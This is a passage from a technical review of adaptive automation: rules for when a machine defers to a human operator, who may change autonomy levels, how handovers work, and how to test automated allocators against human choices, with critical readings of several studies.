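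The total work was similar, at 84 objects under the blind policy and 70 to 100 under the optimal one. The optimal policy had lower average costs, and the difference was very consistent across the 14 participants with valid data (t = 25.61, p = 1.6 × 10⁻¹²).

The blind policy took workload into account but ignored the evidence about each object. Its seven referrals per round were the best fixed number according to the same measurements of human performance. The experiment therefore mainly shows the value of choosing which cases to refer, and provides much less evidence about the value of adjusting the number. In simulations of 25 different problems, the optimal policy's costs were always at least 15% below the blind policy's, but they were almost the same as those of a third policy that referred a fixed number of well-chosen cases. Kaza and colleagues suggest this third policy for jobs where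 frequent changes in workload would tire people.

The t-statistic also reflects how consistent the gain was across participants more than how large it was. Participants apparently all saw the same 12 batches, with the same machine decisions on the objects left to the machine, so their results could not differ much. New batches could give a larger or smaller gain.

The measurements probably overstate how well operators handle heavy loads. The researchers discarded data from the 10 of 28 participants who completed less than 55% of their tasks, the people whom overload affected most. Participants could also rest between rounds, so the measurements leave out fatigue. However, much of the harm from heavy loads came from treating unfinished objects as coin flips. In the tunnels, an unexamined segment would more likely leave a robot waiting, which would delay it but not send it the wrong way.

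### Learning when to defer

Kaza and colleagues measured people's error rates and calculated a rule from them. Other systems learn the rule more directly, from examples or by trial and error. The main kinds differ in their inputs and objectives.

| Approach | Inputs | Objective | Evidence it learns from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to defer | The features of a single case | The fewest errors, whoever decides | Human answers to cases with known correct answers |
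| Reinforcement-learning manager | Views of the surroundings and conditions such as fog or darkness | The highest reward for finishing safely with little switching | Outcomes of repeated trial runs |
| Competence-aware system | The situation, the planned action and the current level | The lowest cost of reaching a goal, including human help | Approvals, refusals and overrides |

Deferral means that the machine passes a single case to a human instead of deciding it. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives the best possible rule when all errors are equally bad and asking the human has no downside. The machine should defer if the human's probability of being right about the case is higher than the probability of the machine's most likely answer.

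This rule is the expected-cost rule with most of the costs left out. When they are included, and an error costs 100 while asking the operator costs 3, the machine should defer only if the operator's probability of being right is more than three percentage points higher than its own.

An automated system should defer to the operator when the operator is more likely to be right. A common shortcut, deferring whenever the machine's confidence falls below a fixed limit, ignores the operator's accuracy. At 60% confidence, the machine should still decide the case if the operator is right only half the time on similar cases, while at 90% it should defer if the operator would be right 97% of the time. Making this comparison requires a record of human answers to cases with known correct answers, covering the kinds of case the system will handle.

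Overall accuracy isn't enough to decide which expert should handle a particular case. In an experiment on blurry or noisy photographs, *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) treated three groups of human labels as three experts and added noise that lowered their average accuracies to 44.5%, 44.3% and 43.2%. These averages alone give almost no reason to prefer one expert to another. The paper's learned rule still found more suitable experts for particular images, and the experts it consulted were right substantially more often than those chosen by a baseline that deferred at random when the machine was unsure.

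The derivation by Nalisnick and colleagues also implies that deferring to the operator reduces errors only when the machine's probabilities are imperfect or the operator has information that the machine lacks. Suppose the machine's probabilities are correct given everything the operator can see, and there is a 70% chance that the left side of the tunnel is passable and a 30% chance that only the right side is. If the operator picks left 80% of the time and right 20% of the time in this situation, the operator is right with probability 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62, lower than the 0.7 the machine gets by always choosing left. The operator's accuracy is a weighted average of the two probabilities, so it can never exceed the larger one.

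Private knowledge is a good reason to keep a human operator involved, but it also makes it hard to tell when to defer to them. Suppose 100 segments look identical to the allocator. The operator heard at the morning briefing which way is clear in 50 of them and gets all of those right, but gets only half of the others right, for an average of 75%. If the machine is right on 80% of both groups, the allocator never defers, and 80 segments go well. Giving the operator the 50 familiar segments would raise this to 90. The 75% estimate therefore leads to a worse allocation, even though it is perfectly calibrated for the whole group.

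Nalisnick and colleagues prove a general version of this result. The allocator, which decides who answers, must be calibrated finely enough to identify the cases that each party handles better. This is impossible when the human relies on information that the system can't observe. A practical response would be to let the operator ask to take a case, or to record the briefing where the allocator can read it.

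Labels from human experts are expensive even when the experts have no private knowledge. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) describes several attempts to reduce the number needed, including a statistical method that handles missing human answers and another that adapts to a new expert from a small set of examples. The paper itself proposes a rule that requires no training for deferral. The rule uses conformal prediction, which gives a set of plausible answers sized to contain the correct one at a chosen rate.

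People also change after the system has learned about them. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) states that its analysis assumes a fixed mix of cases, and that changes in expert behaviour or availability would require a further model. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) addresses experts whose performance changes over time. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) adds the human's accumulated workload to the inputs, so the same case may go to the human early in a shift and to the machine later. It also sets upper and lower limits on the human's share of the work.

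Deferral has only two outcomes, machine or human, so it has no equivalent of the approval level. For the tunnel robot, the method would also need error records for approval, because an operator checking a plan makes different mistakes from one who is steering.

### Managers trained by trial and error

In driving, one choice affects the next. Giving control to a driver who fails to notice an oncoming car may cause no harm for several seconds, and by then it may be too late to return control to the automated system. Reinforcement learning suits such problems because the software uses a numerical reward to learn from the eventual outcome of a series of choices.

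Fuchs, Passarella and Conti (2023), in *Compensating for Sensing Failures via Delegation in Human-AI Hybrid Systems*, trained a manager to choose between two simulated drivers, one standing for a human and one for an autonomous system. At each step, the manager received an image of what each driver could perceive, along with conditions such as weather and light. It earned 100 points for reaching the goal and lost 100 for failing. It also lost one point for each time step and one each time it immediately reversed its last change.

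That final penalty discourages switching only slightly, because a reversal is penalized no more than one extra time step, while success and failure differ by 200 points. The manager will therefore switch often if it estimates that doing so slightly lowers the risk of a crash. This may suit two programs better than a person who has to keep taking control.

The trained manager avoided up to 26 collisions that occurred when a random manager handled the same scenario. It also raised the average reward by up to 127% in one environment and 390% in another, but those percentages depend on where zero falls on the reward scale. For example, a 39-point gain is a 390% increase from a starting reward of 10 points but a 35% increase from 110.

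In *Optimizing Delegation Between Human and AI Collaborative Agents* (2023), the same researchers let team members have different sets of actions. In a maze-like grid, for example, one agent might move one square at a time while another moved three. The manager didn't need to see the individual moves and could learn from where each agent ended up.

*Optimizing Delegation in Collaborative Human-AI Hybrid Teams* (Fuchs, Passarella and Conti, 2024) describes their later system, which is designed to switch drivers much less often. The manager intervenes only when the car breaks a limit on speed or on distance from other vehicles. It then uses a learned comparison to choose who should drive until the next violation, and it may keep the same driver. This avoids the automatic handover that caused problems for the 2019 robot, but the manager can't act on a danger until the car has crossed a limit.

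The reward favoured reaching the goal and penalised colliding most, getting too close to another vehicle less, and speeding least. The researchers tested the manager at a simulated four-way intersection with two other cars that mostly did not try to avoid the team's car. They impaired the drivers' perception in various ways, including through darkness, fog, distraction and an inability to recognise vehicles of certain colours.

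When one driver had no such handicap, the manager learned to rely on that driver and did about as well as that driver alone. Another case paired a human driver who saw badly outside the headlights with an automated driver that often missed cars of a certain colour. In one version of this test, the managed team's success rate was more than 54% higher than the better solo driver's on right turns and more than 175% higher on left turns. The paper's abstract reports a 187% gain over the best solo driver, but its results section gives that number for the left-turn gain over a random manager.

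These results show that a manager can combine two unreliable drivers into a better team when their weaknesses differ, but not that this would work with people. The "human" was a program with the same basic driving rules as the automated driver and different gaps in its vision. It didn't simulate fatigue, resentment at being interrupted or the several seconds a person may need to understand the traffic after taking over. The 2023 sensing study explicitly assumed that both drivers were always ready. Fuchs and colleagues list tests with human users and more realistic simulators as future work.

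Training of this kind also cannot guarantee that the manager will behave safely in a situation it never met. Later work seeks guarantees by calculating a strategy at the design stage. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* starts with a psychological simulation of a driver, which perceives and acts in 50-millisecond cycles, and uses software to reduce its behaviour to a small set of states and transitions. Another program then searches for a strategy that keeps the car safe whatever this simplified driver does. If none exists, the designers can refine the driver model or allow the automation more actions.

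The guarantee covers only behaviour that the simplified model contains. The researchers therefore propose testing each strategy in the full psychological simulation and using any failures to refine the simplified model, though they had not yet done this in their case study. A real driver could still do something that neither the model nor the simulation includes.

### Systems that learn their own competence

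A manager that learns from collisions needs a simulator, because training it with real cars would be too dangerous. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that learns instead from what a human approves, refuses or overrides. The system has four levels of autonomy. The first three, *no autonomy*, *verified autonomy* and *supervised autonomy*, roughly match the tunnel's manual, approval and veto levels. The fourth, *unsupervised autonomy*, involves no human.

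For every situation and action, the system learns how likely each human response is. It then plans the route to its goal with the lowest total penalty, including a penalty for human help, and chooses a level of autonomy for each action along the way.

The best level can depend on how likely the operator is to approve the machine's plans. In the tunnels at low workload, manual control costs 7 and the approval level costs 5: 3 for errors and 2 for checking one plan. If the operator refuses a plan, the machine has to propose another, which adds 2 to the cost. If the operator approves each plan with constant probability *q*, the expected cost of checking is 2/*q*, so the approval level has an expected total cost of 3 + 2/*q*. This total is about 5.2 when *q* is 0.9 and 11 when *q* is 0.25. When *q* is below 0.5, letting the operator drive from the start has a lower expected cost than the approval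 level.

The system also needs to try levels of autonomy that it hasn't used, which could be dangerous. Basich and colleagues therefore require it to get a human's permission before it explores a level outside its current limits. They suggest setting strict limits at first where failure would have serious consequences, such as near pedestrians, and looser ones where the consequences would be minor.

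The limits can also reflect whether it is safe to wait. In one of their simulations, a self-driving car has to pass an obstacle by entering the oncoming lane. Before it enters the lane, it can initially either hand over control or ask for approval. Once it is in the lane, stopping to wait for an answer would be dangerous, so it can either hand over control or continue under supervision.

In another simulation, a delivery robot crossed a campus with busy roads and doors of different colours. The table gives the share of its actions at each level of autonomy as it repeated the same delivery.

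| Delivery attempt | No autonomy | Verified | Supervised | Unsupervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12.5% | 45.8% | 0% | 41.7% |
| After 25 | 25.0% | 12.5% | 50.0% | 12.5% |
| After 100 | 18.2% | 0% | 0% | 81.8% |
| After 150 | 12.5% | 0% | 0% | 87.5% |

The robot stopped using the two middle levels of autonomy because, under the penalties set in this simulation, human help at those levels didn't bring enough benefit to outweigh its penalty. It eventually asked the human to take over a few actions completely and did the rest alone.

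The delivery robot needed about 275 human responses to choose the best level in nearly every situation it could still reach on this delivery. With random destinations, it needed about 375 responses, and took around 450 deliveries to do the same across the whole campus. The self-driving car chose the best level in almost 90% of situations after fewer than 60 responses. These numbers are manageable, and the responses came from help the human was already giving. But both experiments were simulations, and Basich and colleagues left trials with people for later.

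The proof that the system eventually finds the best level assumes that the human responds consistently and that the pattern of responses stabilizes. It also requires the system to keep encountering every situation, since a robot that repeats one delivery will learn little about the rest of the campus.

Consistent human responses can also look random if the robot is missing a relevant fact. Basich and colleagues give the example of a robot that can open doors by pushing but not by pulling, and can't tell push doors from pull doors. A sensible human approves some attempts and refuses others, but the robot can't predict which. *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (Basich, Svegliato and Zilberstein, 2020) followed this up with a method that uses human feedback to find features missing from the robot's model. Adding those features helped the robot predict when people would step in.

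Basich and colleagues define "competence" as the lowest-cost level of autonomy given how the human responds, and they say it doesn't measure the machine's underlying abilities. The system can therefore end up learning operators' habits, as can a model trained on people's own changes of level. Basich and colleagues expect people's responses to improve as they watch the system perform, and suggest an initial training period and shared criteria for feedback. That could work where operators see the machine succeed under supervision, but operators who refuse every plan in advance would have no successes to see.

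## Who may change the level, and how control changes hands

Once a rule has picked a level of autonomy for the next segment, someone or something must have the authority to apply it. Designers can give that authority to the allocator, a person or both.

### Four arrangements

| Arrangement | If the person does nothing | Where it fits | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The allocator recommends a change | The level stays the same | Ample time and costly errors | A busy person ignores good advice |
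| It makes the change after approval | The level stays the same | Changes that are costly to get wrong or hard to undo | A needed change waits for an answer |
| It makes the change unless vetoed | The level changes when time runs out | Little time and changes that are easy to undo | A bad change goes through unnoticed |
| Either side may switch | The allocator may still change it | Each side notices problems that the other misses | The two keep reversing each other |

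The first three correspond to levels 4, 5 and 6 of the ten-level scale, applied to allocation instead of driving. An allocator could therefore put the tunnel robot under manual control unless the supervisor vetoes the change.

Approval and veto give different results only when the person doesn't answer in time. Suppose the allocator's proposals are right with probability *c*, blocking a good change costs *M*, and making a bad one costs *W*. The expected cost of no answer is then:

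- under approval: *cM*
- under veto: (1 − *c*)*W*

If *c* is 0.9, *M* is 5 and *W* is 20, the expected loss when the supervisor doesn't answer is 4.5 under approval and 2 under veto, so veto is better. Beside a pressurised pipe, where *W* might be 100, the expected loss under veto rises to 10, so approval is better. If the supervisor can quickly undo a bad change, *W* is small, which favours veto. Time pressure makes supervisors more likely not to answer, so the choice between approval and veto matters more.

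*Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) reviews experiments on whether the person or the system should decide when to turn automation on, and the results don't consistently favour either. In one experiment, people managed resources more efficiently when they made that decision. In another, automation that turned itself on worked better when workload could jump unexpectedly. Tired people were also less likely to turn automation on when they were supposed to. This fits an argument Inagaki takes from the engineer William Rouse, that a person with enough spare attention to instruct an aid could probably manage without it.

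The best arrangement can also depend on the measure used. Inagaki describes a simulation that compared levels 5, 6 and 7 in an emergency procedure for a leaking steam generator in a nuclear plant. Level 6 had the shortest expected completion time, while level 7, at which the machine acts and then reports, had the lowest workload.

*Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force* (Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues, 2026) presents pilot data on a version of the approval arrangement. In a flight simulator, an AI recommended taking over altitude and heading, and the pilot could accept or refuse. Average mission performance was 89%, compared with 81% when pilots had an autopilot they could activate themselves and 64% with no assistance. Average workload was lowest with the AI. The paper lists the sessions as no assistance, autopilot, then AI, with the sequence repeated once. If the pilots flew them in that order,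 practice could explain part of the improvement.

### When there is no time for approval

Inagaki argues that the machine must sometimes act without approval, and gives the example of an engine-failure alert that appears while an aircraft is accelerating along the runway. The rule is to abort the take-off if the aircraft is below a critical speed called V1, and otherwise to continue and then make an emergency landing. The pilot has only a second or two to notice the alert, understand it, decide and begin to stop.

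The argument has three premises:

- The sensor can give a false alert.
- The pilot can misread the situation or hesitate, partly because a burst tyre or a bird strike may resemble an engine failure.
- Wrong and late decisions have costs that depend on the situation.

Inagaki compares the expected loss after an engine-failure alert if the pilot has authority with the expected loss if the computer does. Far below V1, the pilot should decide. Just below V1, the computer should decide if the pilot might hesitate over whether the engine has really failed. Between these speeds, who should decide depends on the circumstances.

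A simplified version with invented numbers gives the same three zones. The aircraft is below V1, and the computer aborts at once after every alert, at a cost of 10. The pilot recognises half of the false alerts and continues at no cost. In all other cases the pilot aborts, but with probability *l* does so too late and runs off the runway, at a cost of 200. If a share *q* of alerts is real, the pilot's expected cost is:

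(*q* + (1 − *q*)/2) × (10 + 190*l*)

The value of *q* depends heavily on how rare engine failures are. Suppose an engine fails on one take-off in 100,000 and the sensor always detects it. If the sensor gives two false alerts per 100,000 take-offs, only a third of its alerts are real. If it gives one false alert per million take-offs, ten in eleven are real.

| Chance that the pilot aborts too late | Pilot's cost if 1 in 3 alerts is real | Pilot's cost if 10 in 11 are real | Computer's cost |
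|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (far below V1) | 6.7 | 9.5 | 10 |
| 2% (in between) | 9.2 | 13.2 | 10 |
| 10% (almost at V1) | 19.3 | 27.7 | 10 |

False alarms favour leaving the decision to the pilot, and in the middle row they change the better choice from the computer to the pilot. Almost at V1, the computer is better at any false-alarm rate, because the pilot still acts on half of the false alerts and risks doing so too late. That result depends on how well the pilot recognises false alerts. If four in five alerts were false and the pilot recognised nine in ten of them, the pilot's cost would be 8.1 even with a 10% chance of a late abort. But a pilot who recognised false alerts that reliably would probably also hesitate less.

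Inagaki's conclusion therefore holds at moderate false-alarm rates, but it must be rechecked for each sensor. It also depends on the computer being able to choose the right action once it has detected the problem. This is easier during take-off, where a fixed rule applies, than when there is an unfamiliar obstruction in a tunnel.

One alternative is to help the pilot decide faster. An "Engine failure" message means the pilot should abort the takeoff before V1 but continue it after V1, so Inagaki suggests displaying "Go" or "Abort" directly. In a later experiment, however, decisions were less accurate with better displays alone than when authority could pass between human and computer. Parasuraman and Byrne (2002) summarise Inagaki's model as giving control to automation when the human cannot respond effectively in the time available.

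In some combat aircraft, the computer can already take control from the pilot. When a crash into the ground is imminent, it warns the pilot to pull up and takes over only if the pilot doesn't respond. Itoh, Inagaki and Moray (1999) point out in *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety* that people won't necessarily accept a computer having this authority, even if it is necessary for safety.

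### Asking, waiting and taking control back

Most decisions allow more than two seconds, so the allocator can ask a person and keep the option of acting later. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) calls such a plan a *transfer-of-control strategy*. For example, H(5)A gives the human five minutes to decide, then lets the software agent decide if the human has not. A strategy can also include a step, D, that allows more time for the decision by changing the plans of others involved, for instance by postponing a meeting.

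The idea came from problems with Electric Elves, a system that gave members of a research group software assistants called Fridays. A Friday could reschedule its user's meetings or volunteer the user for a presentation. The first version learned from examples when to ask the user, but then waited indefinitely for an answer while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers added a five-minute limit, after which Friday acted by itself. One Friday then wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the limit ran out. Another postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

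Scerri and colleagues replaced the fixed rule with a calculation. If the human has until time *T* to answer, the expected value of asking first is:

∫₀ᵀ *p*(*t*) [*Q*ₕ − *W*(*t*)] d*t* + *P*(no answer by *T*) × [*Q*ₐ − *W*(*T*)]

Here *p*(*t*) is the probability density of an answer at time *t*, *Q*ₕ and *Q*ₐ are the values of the human's and the agent's decisions, and *W*(*t*) is the value lost by waiting until *t*.

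Suppose the tunnel robot has stopped at the fallen bracket, and the operator's choice of route is worth 8 units more than the robot's. Each minute of waiting loses 1 unit. The operator takes five minutes on average to answer, with the same chance of answering in each minute that the robot waits. The expected further loss is therefore 5 units, however long the robot has already waited. This is less than 8, so the robot should keep waiting. If a repair crew then needs the tunnel and each minute loses 3 units, the expected loss rises to 15, and the robot should choose the route itself.

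The right time for a system to take control back from a user who hasn't answered depends on when waiting becomes more harmful or an answer becomes less likely. If neither changes, a time limit has no benefit. In Electric Elves, users took about five minutes to answer at a workstation and an hour on a handheld device, so no single limit suited both.

The robot could also ask the crew to come 15 minutes later, which would keep the penalty for waiting at 1 per minute. The operator has a 95% chance of answering in that time, so the delay is worth 0.95 × (8 − 5), or about 2.9 units. The robot should ask for the delay only if the inconvenience to the crew is less than that. A delay is most useful when an answer is moderately likely, because it adds little if the operator answers quickly anyway or rarely answers at all.

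A later version of Friday calculated its strategies in this way and made thousands of decisions over several months. Scerri and colleagues report that the decisions were consistently sensible, though they were judging a system they had designed and used in their own research group. Some users wanted guarantees, so the researchers let them forbid or require particular actions.

### The handover, step by step

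Even a well-timed transfer can fail if the operator isn't ready. In the tunnels, a handover from machine to operator could have four steps:

1. **Warning.** The machine signals that it will need the operator in 40 seconds, when the robot reaches a flooded stretch.
2. **Reason.** The screen shows that the laser scanner can't measure the water's depth.
3. **Acceptance.** The operator presses a button to take control. Until then, the machine remains responsible for the robot.
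4. **Confirmation.** The screen shows that the operator is now driving, along with the robot's speed and direction.

The warning has to come early enough for the operator to notice it, understand the situation and accept control. If these steps take 10, 20 and 5 seconds, the operator will be ready after 35 seconds. If another alarm delays noticing by 15 seconds, the operator will need 50 seconds and will be too late. The robot should then stop before it reaches the water. An aircraft can't stop in the air, so it needs earlier warnings or automation that can continue safely.

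*Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (Webb and Hunt, 2026) recommends deciding before a mission what will trigger a change of level and who will be responsible for what. This is especially important when the system itself starts the change.

Sometimes automation needs an answer from the operator but doesn't need the operator to take over. Nylin, Lundberg and Johansson Westberg, in *Autonomy Degradation Workspace*, propose that automation consult the operator at a suitable moment and at the level of detail the operator normally works with. In their scripted air-traffic example, two aircraft are on course to pass too close to each other. The best solution is to turn one slightly right, but this would take it too near the next controller's airspace. The automation can't negotiate with that controller, so it asks the controller it works with. The timing of such questions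 adapts to the operator's situation, while the level of detail stays fixed so that the operator knows what to expect.

One way a handover can go wrong is *surprise*, when the automation does something the operator didn't expect. Inagaki describes the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg. The pilots meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the computer had a command to descend at 3,300 feet per minute. The pilots missed clues to the difference on the displays. A confirmation should therefore include who is in control and what the machine is about to do, in units that are hard to confuse.

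Confusion about who was in control contributed to the crash of an Airbus A300 at Nagoya in 1994. The pilot had accidentally set the autopilot to abort the landing and climb, then tried to land without properly cancelling the command. The autopilot countered the pilot's inputs as if they were a disturbance, and each pushed harder against the other. Operators and the system also competed for control in Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin's experiment with a remotely driven robot.

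The operator may also be unable to take over in time. In Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace*, Pritchett criticises systems that expect people to watch for subtle problems and take over instantly, often in situations they rarely practise. She adds that most autonomous systems can't detect their own limits and signal for help. The operator may therefore get no warning that they need to take over.

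### Does it help to explain the change, or to ask first?

Giving a reason for a change of level and waiting for the operator to accept it both take some of the operator's attention. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (2026), Vogl, Atchley and colleagues tested the two features separately at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory. The participants were 24 qualified Army aviators, 23 men and one woman, with an average of about 2,590 flight hours. They handled four simulated cockpit tasks at once: watching warning lights, answering radio calls, tracking a target and managing fuel.

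An allocator used a model of task demands to estimate workload, and automated a task when the estimate became too high or returned one when it became too low. Each aviator completed four ten-minute rounds, one for each combination of display and handoff:

- The *transparent* display had an extra panel with the estimated workload, the thresholds for changing control and some settings. The *opaque* display had only the automation switches.
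- In a *voluntary* handoff, a switch changed colour to suggest a change, and the aviator decided. In a *forced* handoff, the system made the change and the aviator could not reverse it.

The researchers measured workload through ratings, task scores, heart activity and pupil size. To measure situation awareness, they tracked gaze and froze the simulation to ask participants what was happening, what it meant and what would happen next. Trust measures included a questionnaire, use of the automation and time spent looking at automated tasks.

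Vogl and colleagues concluded that transparency increased workload and that opaque displays improved comprehension and projection (anticipating what comes next). They also concluded that voluntary handoffs improved comprehension and trust, and they recommended an opaque display with voluntary handoffs as the default. The study's averages support only some of these conclusions.

| Measure | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
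|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload rating (out of 100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Radio task score | 47.7 | 61.7 | 40.8 | 76.7 |
| Comprehension (0 to 1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection (0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Share of gaze time on fuel task while automated | 18.0% | 12.4% | 33.3% | 13.6% |

Workload ratings did not differ significantly between the displays. Multitasking efficiency and scores on the warning-light task were better with the transparent display, although the written conclusions give the opposite result for multitasking efficiency. The researchers reversed the sign of these scores before the analysis, which may explain the mistake. Projection, which they did not reverse, was also much better with the transparent display. Only comprehension was better with the opaque display. These results don't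 justify hiding the reasons for a change.

The evidence for voluntary handoffs is better. Comprehension and radio scores were clearly higher with them, although aviators noticed the simulation's present state slightly better with forced handoffs. Some of the comprehension advantage may come from the questions. One was about which tasks had been automated, which is easier to remember after turning the automation on oneself. Radio scores may have been higher partly because aviators chose to automate the radio task more often, and the automation was set to score about 80%.

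Handoff method had a significant effect on the trust measures as a group (p = 0.002), but not on questionnaire answers about trust. The only individual measure that differed significantly was the time spent looking at the automated fuel task. Less checking could reflect greater trust, or aviators may have automated the task when it needed less attention. Forced handoffs removed the aviators' ability to choose automation, so the study can't separate the effect of being asked first from the effect of having that choice.

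### Letting people steer with spoken requests

An operator can also influence allocation without approving every change. In *Dynamic Human-Robot Role Allocation through Entropy-Based Monitoring and LLM Reasoning*, Merlo, Lagomarsino and colleagues (2026) tested a system that used a language model to interpret spoken requests. People and a robot arm assembled 14 flat shapes into pictures of a person and a tree.

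The robot gave each available piece a cost and placed the one with the lowest cost. Pieces farther from the person's hand had lower costs. The language model multiplied a piece's cost by 0.01 if the person wanted the robot to place it, or by 100 if the person wanted to place it. If a nearby piece had a cost of 1 and a distant one 0.4, the robot would normally choose the distant piece. If the person asked the robot to place the nearby piece, its cost would fall to 0.01 and the robot would choose it instead. A cost of zero marked a piece that the robot could not place yet and ruled it out whatever the person asked.

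Fourteen students and staff did the assembly once under each of two conditions, in random order. In one, they steered the robot by voice and chose their own pieces. In the other, the system assigned pieces to the person and the robot, and people could place only the pieces assigned to them.

With spoken requests, people found the robot's choices clearer and more predictable, felt less frustrated, finished faster and spent less time waiting. Mental demand did not differ significantly. Twelve of the 14 participants preferred spoken requests and one had no preference. One preferred the system's assignments and trusted them without understanding the reasons.

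The two conditions differed in who chose the pieces as well as in the spoken requests. When people could choose their own pieces, they placed 8.7 on average, compared with a fixed seven when the system assigned them. They could therefore have finished faster and felt freer even without the language model. Separating the two effects would require a version with free choice but no spoken requests.

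The researchers also asked people which factors had influenced the allocation. In the spoken-request condition, everyone correctly named voice commands. When the system assigned everything, a reported 31% correctly named task constraints and distance from the hand, 38% could not understand the reasons, 30% had not paid attention and 1% thought the choices were random. These percentages can't be right for 14 people, each of whom would count for about 7%, but they suggest that most participants did not understand the system's assignments.

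People can more easily tell that the robot followed their own request than work out why a system chose a particular piece. Merlo and colleagues don't report how many people in the spoken-request condition also recognised the effects of distance and task constraints. Requests may therefore have made the robot more predictable without helping people understand what else affected its choices. Requests also took effect only at the robot's next choice, so they could not stop an action already under way.

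## Testing the system's allocations against human ones

An allocator is worth having only if it picks better levels of autonomy than a person would. This is hard to test because the allocator and the supervisor often choose the same level, and when they differ, the robot can drive the segment at only one of the two levels.

### Only the disputed segments count

Suppose the supervisor and the allocator each pick a level for every segment. Where they pick the same one, the robot and the operator do the same things, so the cost is the same. Any difference in performance must come from the segments where they disagree:

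average gain per segment = share of segments in dispute × average gain per disputed segment

Suppose the allocator and the supervisor disagree on 60% of segments. In two thirds of these disagreements, the allocator's level costs 3.5 less than the supervisor's. This can happen, for example, when the allocator chooses veto for a busy operator and the supervisor prefers approval. In the other third, the allocator's level costs 4 more. The allocator therefore saves an average of ⅔ × 3.5 − ⅓ × 4 = 1 per disagreement, or 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 per segment overall.

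If the allocator had the better level in only a third of the disputes, it would lose 0.9 per segment instead. Agreement is 40% in both cases. The disagreement rate limits how much the choice between supervisor and allocator can matter, but it does not indicate which of them is better. With these costs, the allocator comes out ahead if it has the better level in more than about 53% of disputes. (The formula needs the raw share of disputes, so a chance-corrected figure won't do.)

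The formula assumes that a level gives the same results whoever chose it, which may be false. Choosing takes attention, and so does adjusting to somebody else's choice. If operators need an extra unit of attention per segment to adjust to the allocator's choices, the gain of 0.6 becomes a loss of 0.4. Effects can also carry over between segments. An operator who has driven the last ten segments reaches the next one more tired, so results may be worse even on a segment where everyone agrees on the level.

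### The outcome that nobody sees

If the supervisor's choice always takes effect, the plant's records contain what each disputed segment cost at the level the supervisor chose, but not what it would have cost at the allocator's level. Comparing disputed segments with the others doesn't help, because people and software probably disagree most about unusual segments. If disputed segments cost 12 on average and the rest cost 6, the supervisor's choices may have raised the cost of the disputed ones or kept it from reaching 20.

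Random assignment solves this problem. The supervisor and the allocator each record a choice before either can influence the other. When the choices differ and the plant's rules permit both levels, software picks one at random. The gain per dispute is the difference in average cost between disputed segments run at the supervisor's level and those run at the allocator's.

The test can require a very large number of segments. If an error causes a loss of 100 and happens on 9% of segments, the loss per segment has a standard deviation of about 29. Measuring a gain of 1 per disputed segment with a standard error of 0.5 would take roughly 6,500 disputed segments on each side, or about 22,000 segments in all at a 60% disagreement rate. Assigning whole shifts at random would also capture tiredness and the effort of adjusting, but would take about 36,000 segments for the same relative precision,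 because segments where the human and the system agree add noise. Experiments that measure a less variable outcome, such as completion time instead of rare accidents, can be much smaller.

Another solution is to use a simulator to run the same segment twice from the same starting point. Jiang and colleagues did something similar by continuing their tunnel simulation from each participant's waypoint. The result is then only as good as the simulation of the operator. For some tasks, researchers can instead have both the person and the machine do every case, then calculate the result of any division of the work. This is possible with photographs, but not with steering, where each action changes what the driver faces next.

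The most direct test would have an automated allocator and separate human supervisors each set operators' levels of autonomy, and would measure performance, agreement and trust together. Experiments like this are hard to find, so the evidence is indirect. Most of it compares software with operators who allocated autonomy while also doing the task.

### Switching control of a robot

In *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin ran the experiments closest to the tunnel example. They used the fuzzy-logic allocator that had replaced their failed threshold rule. Like that rule, it switched control between the operator and the robot when progress was much slower than expected, but it did not switch while the robot was reversing, because whoever was driving was probably getting out of a tight spot.

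In the first experiment, 16 people took a simulated robot through a small arena and back. Whether the operator or the robot was the better driver changed along the route. In one area, artificial noise in the laser scanner made the robot's own navigation worse. In another, the operator had to compare pictures of rotated objects and was told to put this task first.

| Average per run | Only the operator switches | Either may switch | Only the allocator switches |
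|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | 418.5 s | 374.2 s | 392.3 s |
| Time for a set of pictures | 40.0 s | 34.5 s | 33.2 s |
| Workload rating | 43.6 | 33.2 | 28.9 |
| Changes of control | 10.4 | 13.6 | 3.1 |

With the allocator, people finished faster and reported less workload. They also compared the pictures about as quickly as when they had no robot to look after (34 seconds). Collisions were rare and did not differ significantly.

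The main weakness is that all 16 people had done the operator-only runs seven months earlier, in the same arena with the same tasks. The researchers acknowledge that practice could explain some or all of the improvement. The fastest times came in the runs where either the operator or the allocator could switch control, but these are especially hard to credit to the allocator because it made only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches on average, and none for four people.

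The allocator-only runs are a better test of the system's allocations. People finished these runs 6% faster than the operator-only runs. They could not switch at all in the allocator-only runs, so better switching on their part can't explain the difference, though practice at driving and at the picture task still could.

Participants used both arrangements with the allocator in the later experiment, in balanced order, so the seven-month gap does not affect this comparison. Runs were 18 seconds faster when the operator could also switch than when only the allocator could, a significant difference, although people found it slightly more work. This is the fairest comparison in the experiment, and it favours keeping the operator's authority to switch.

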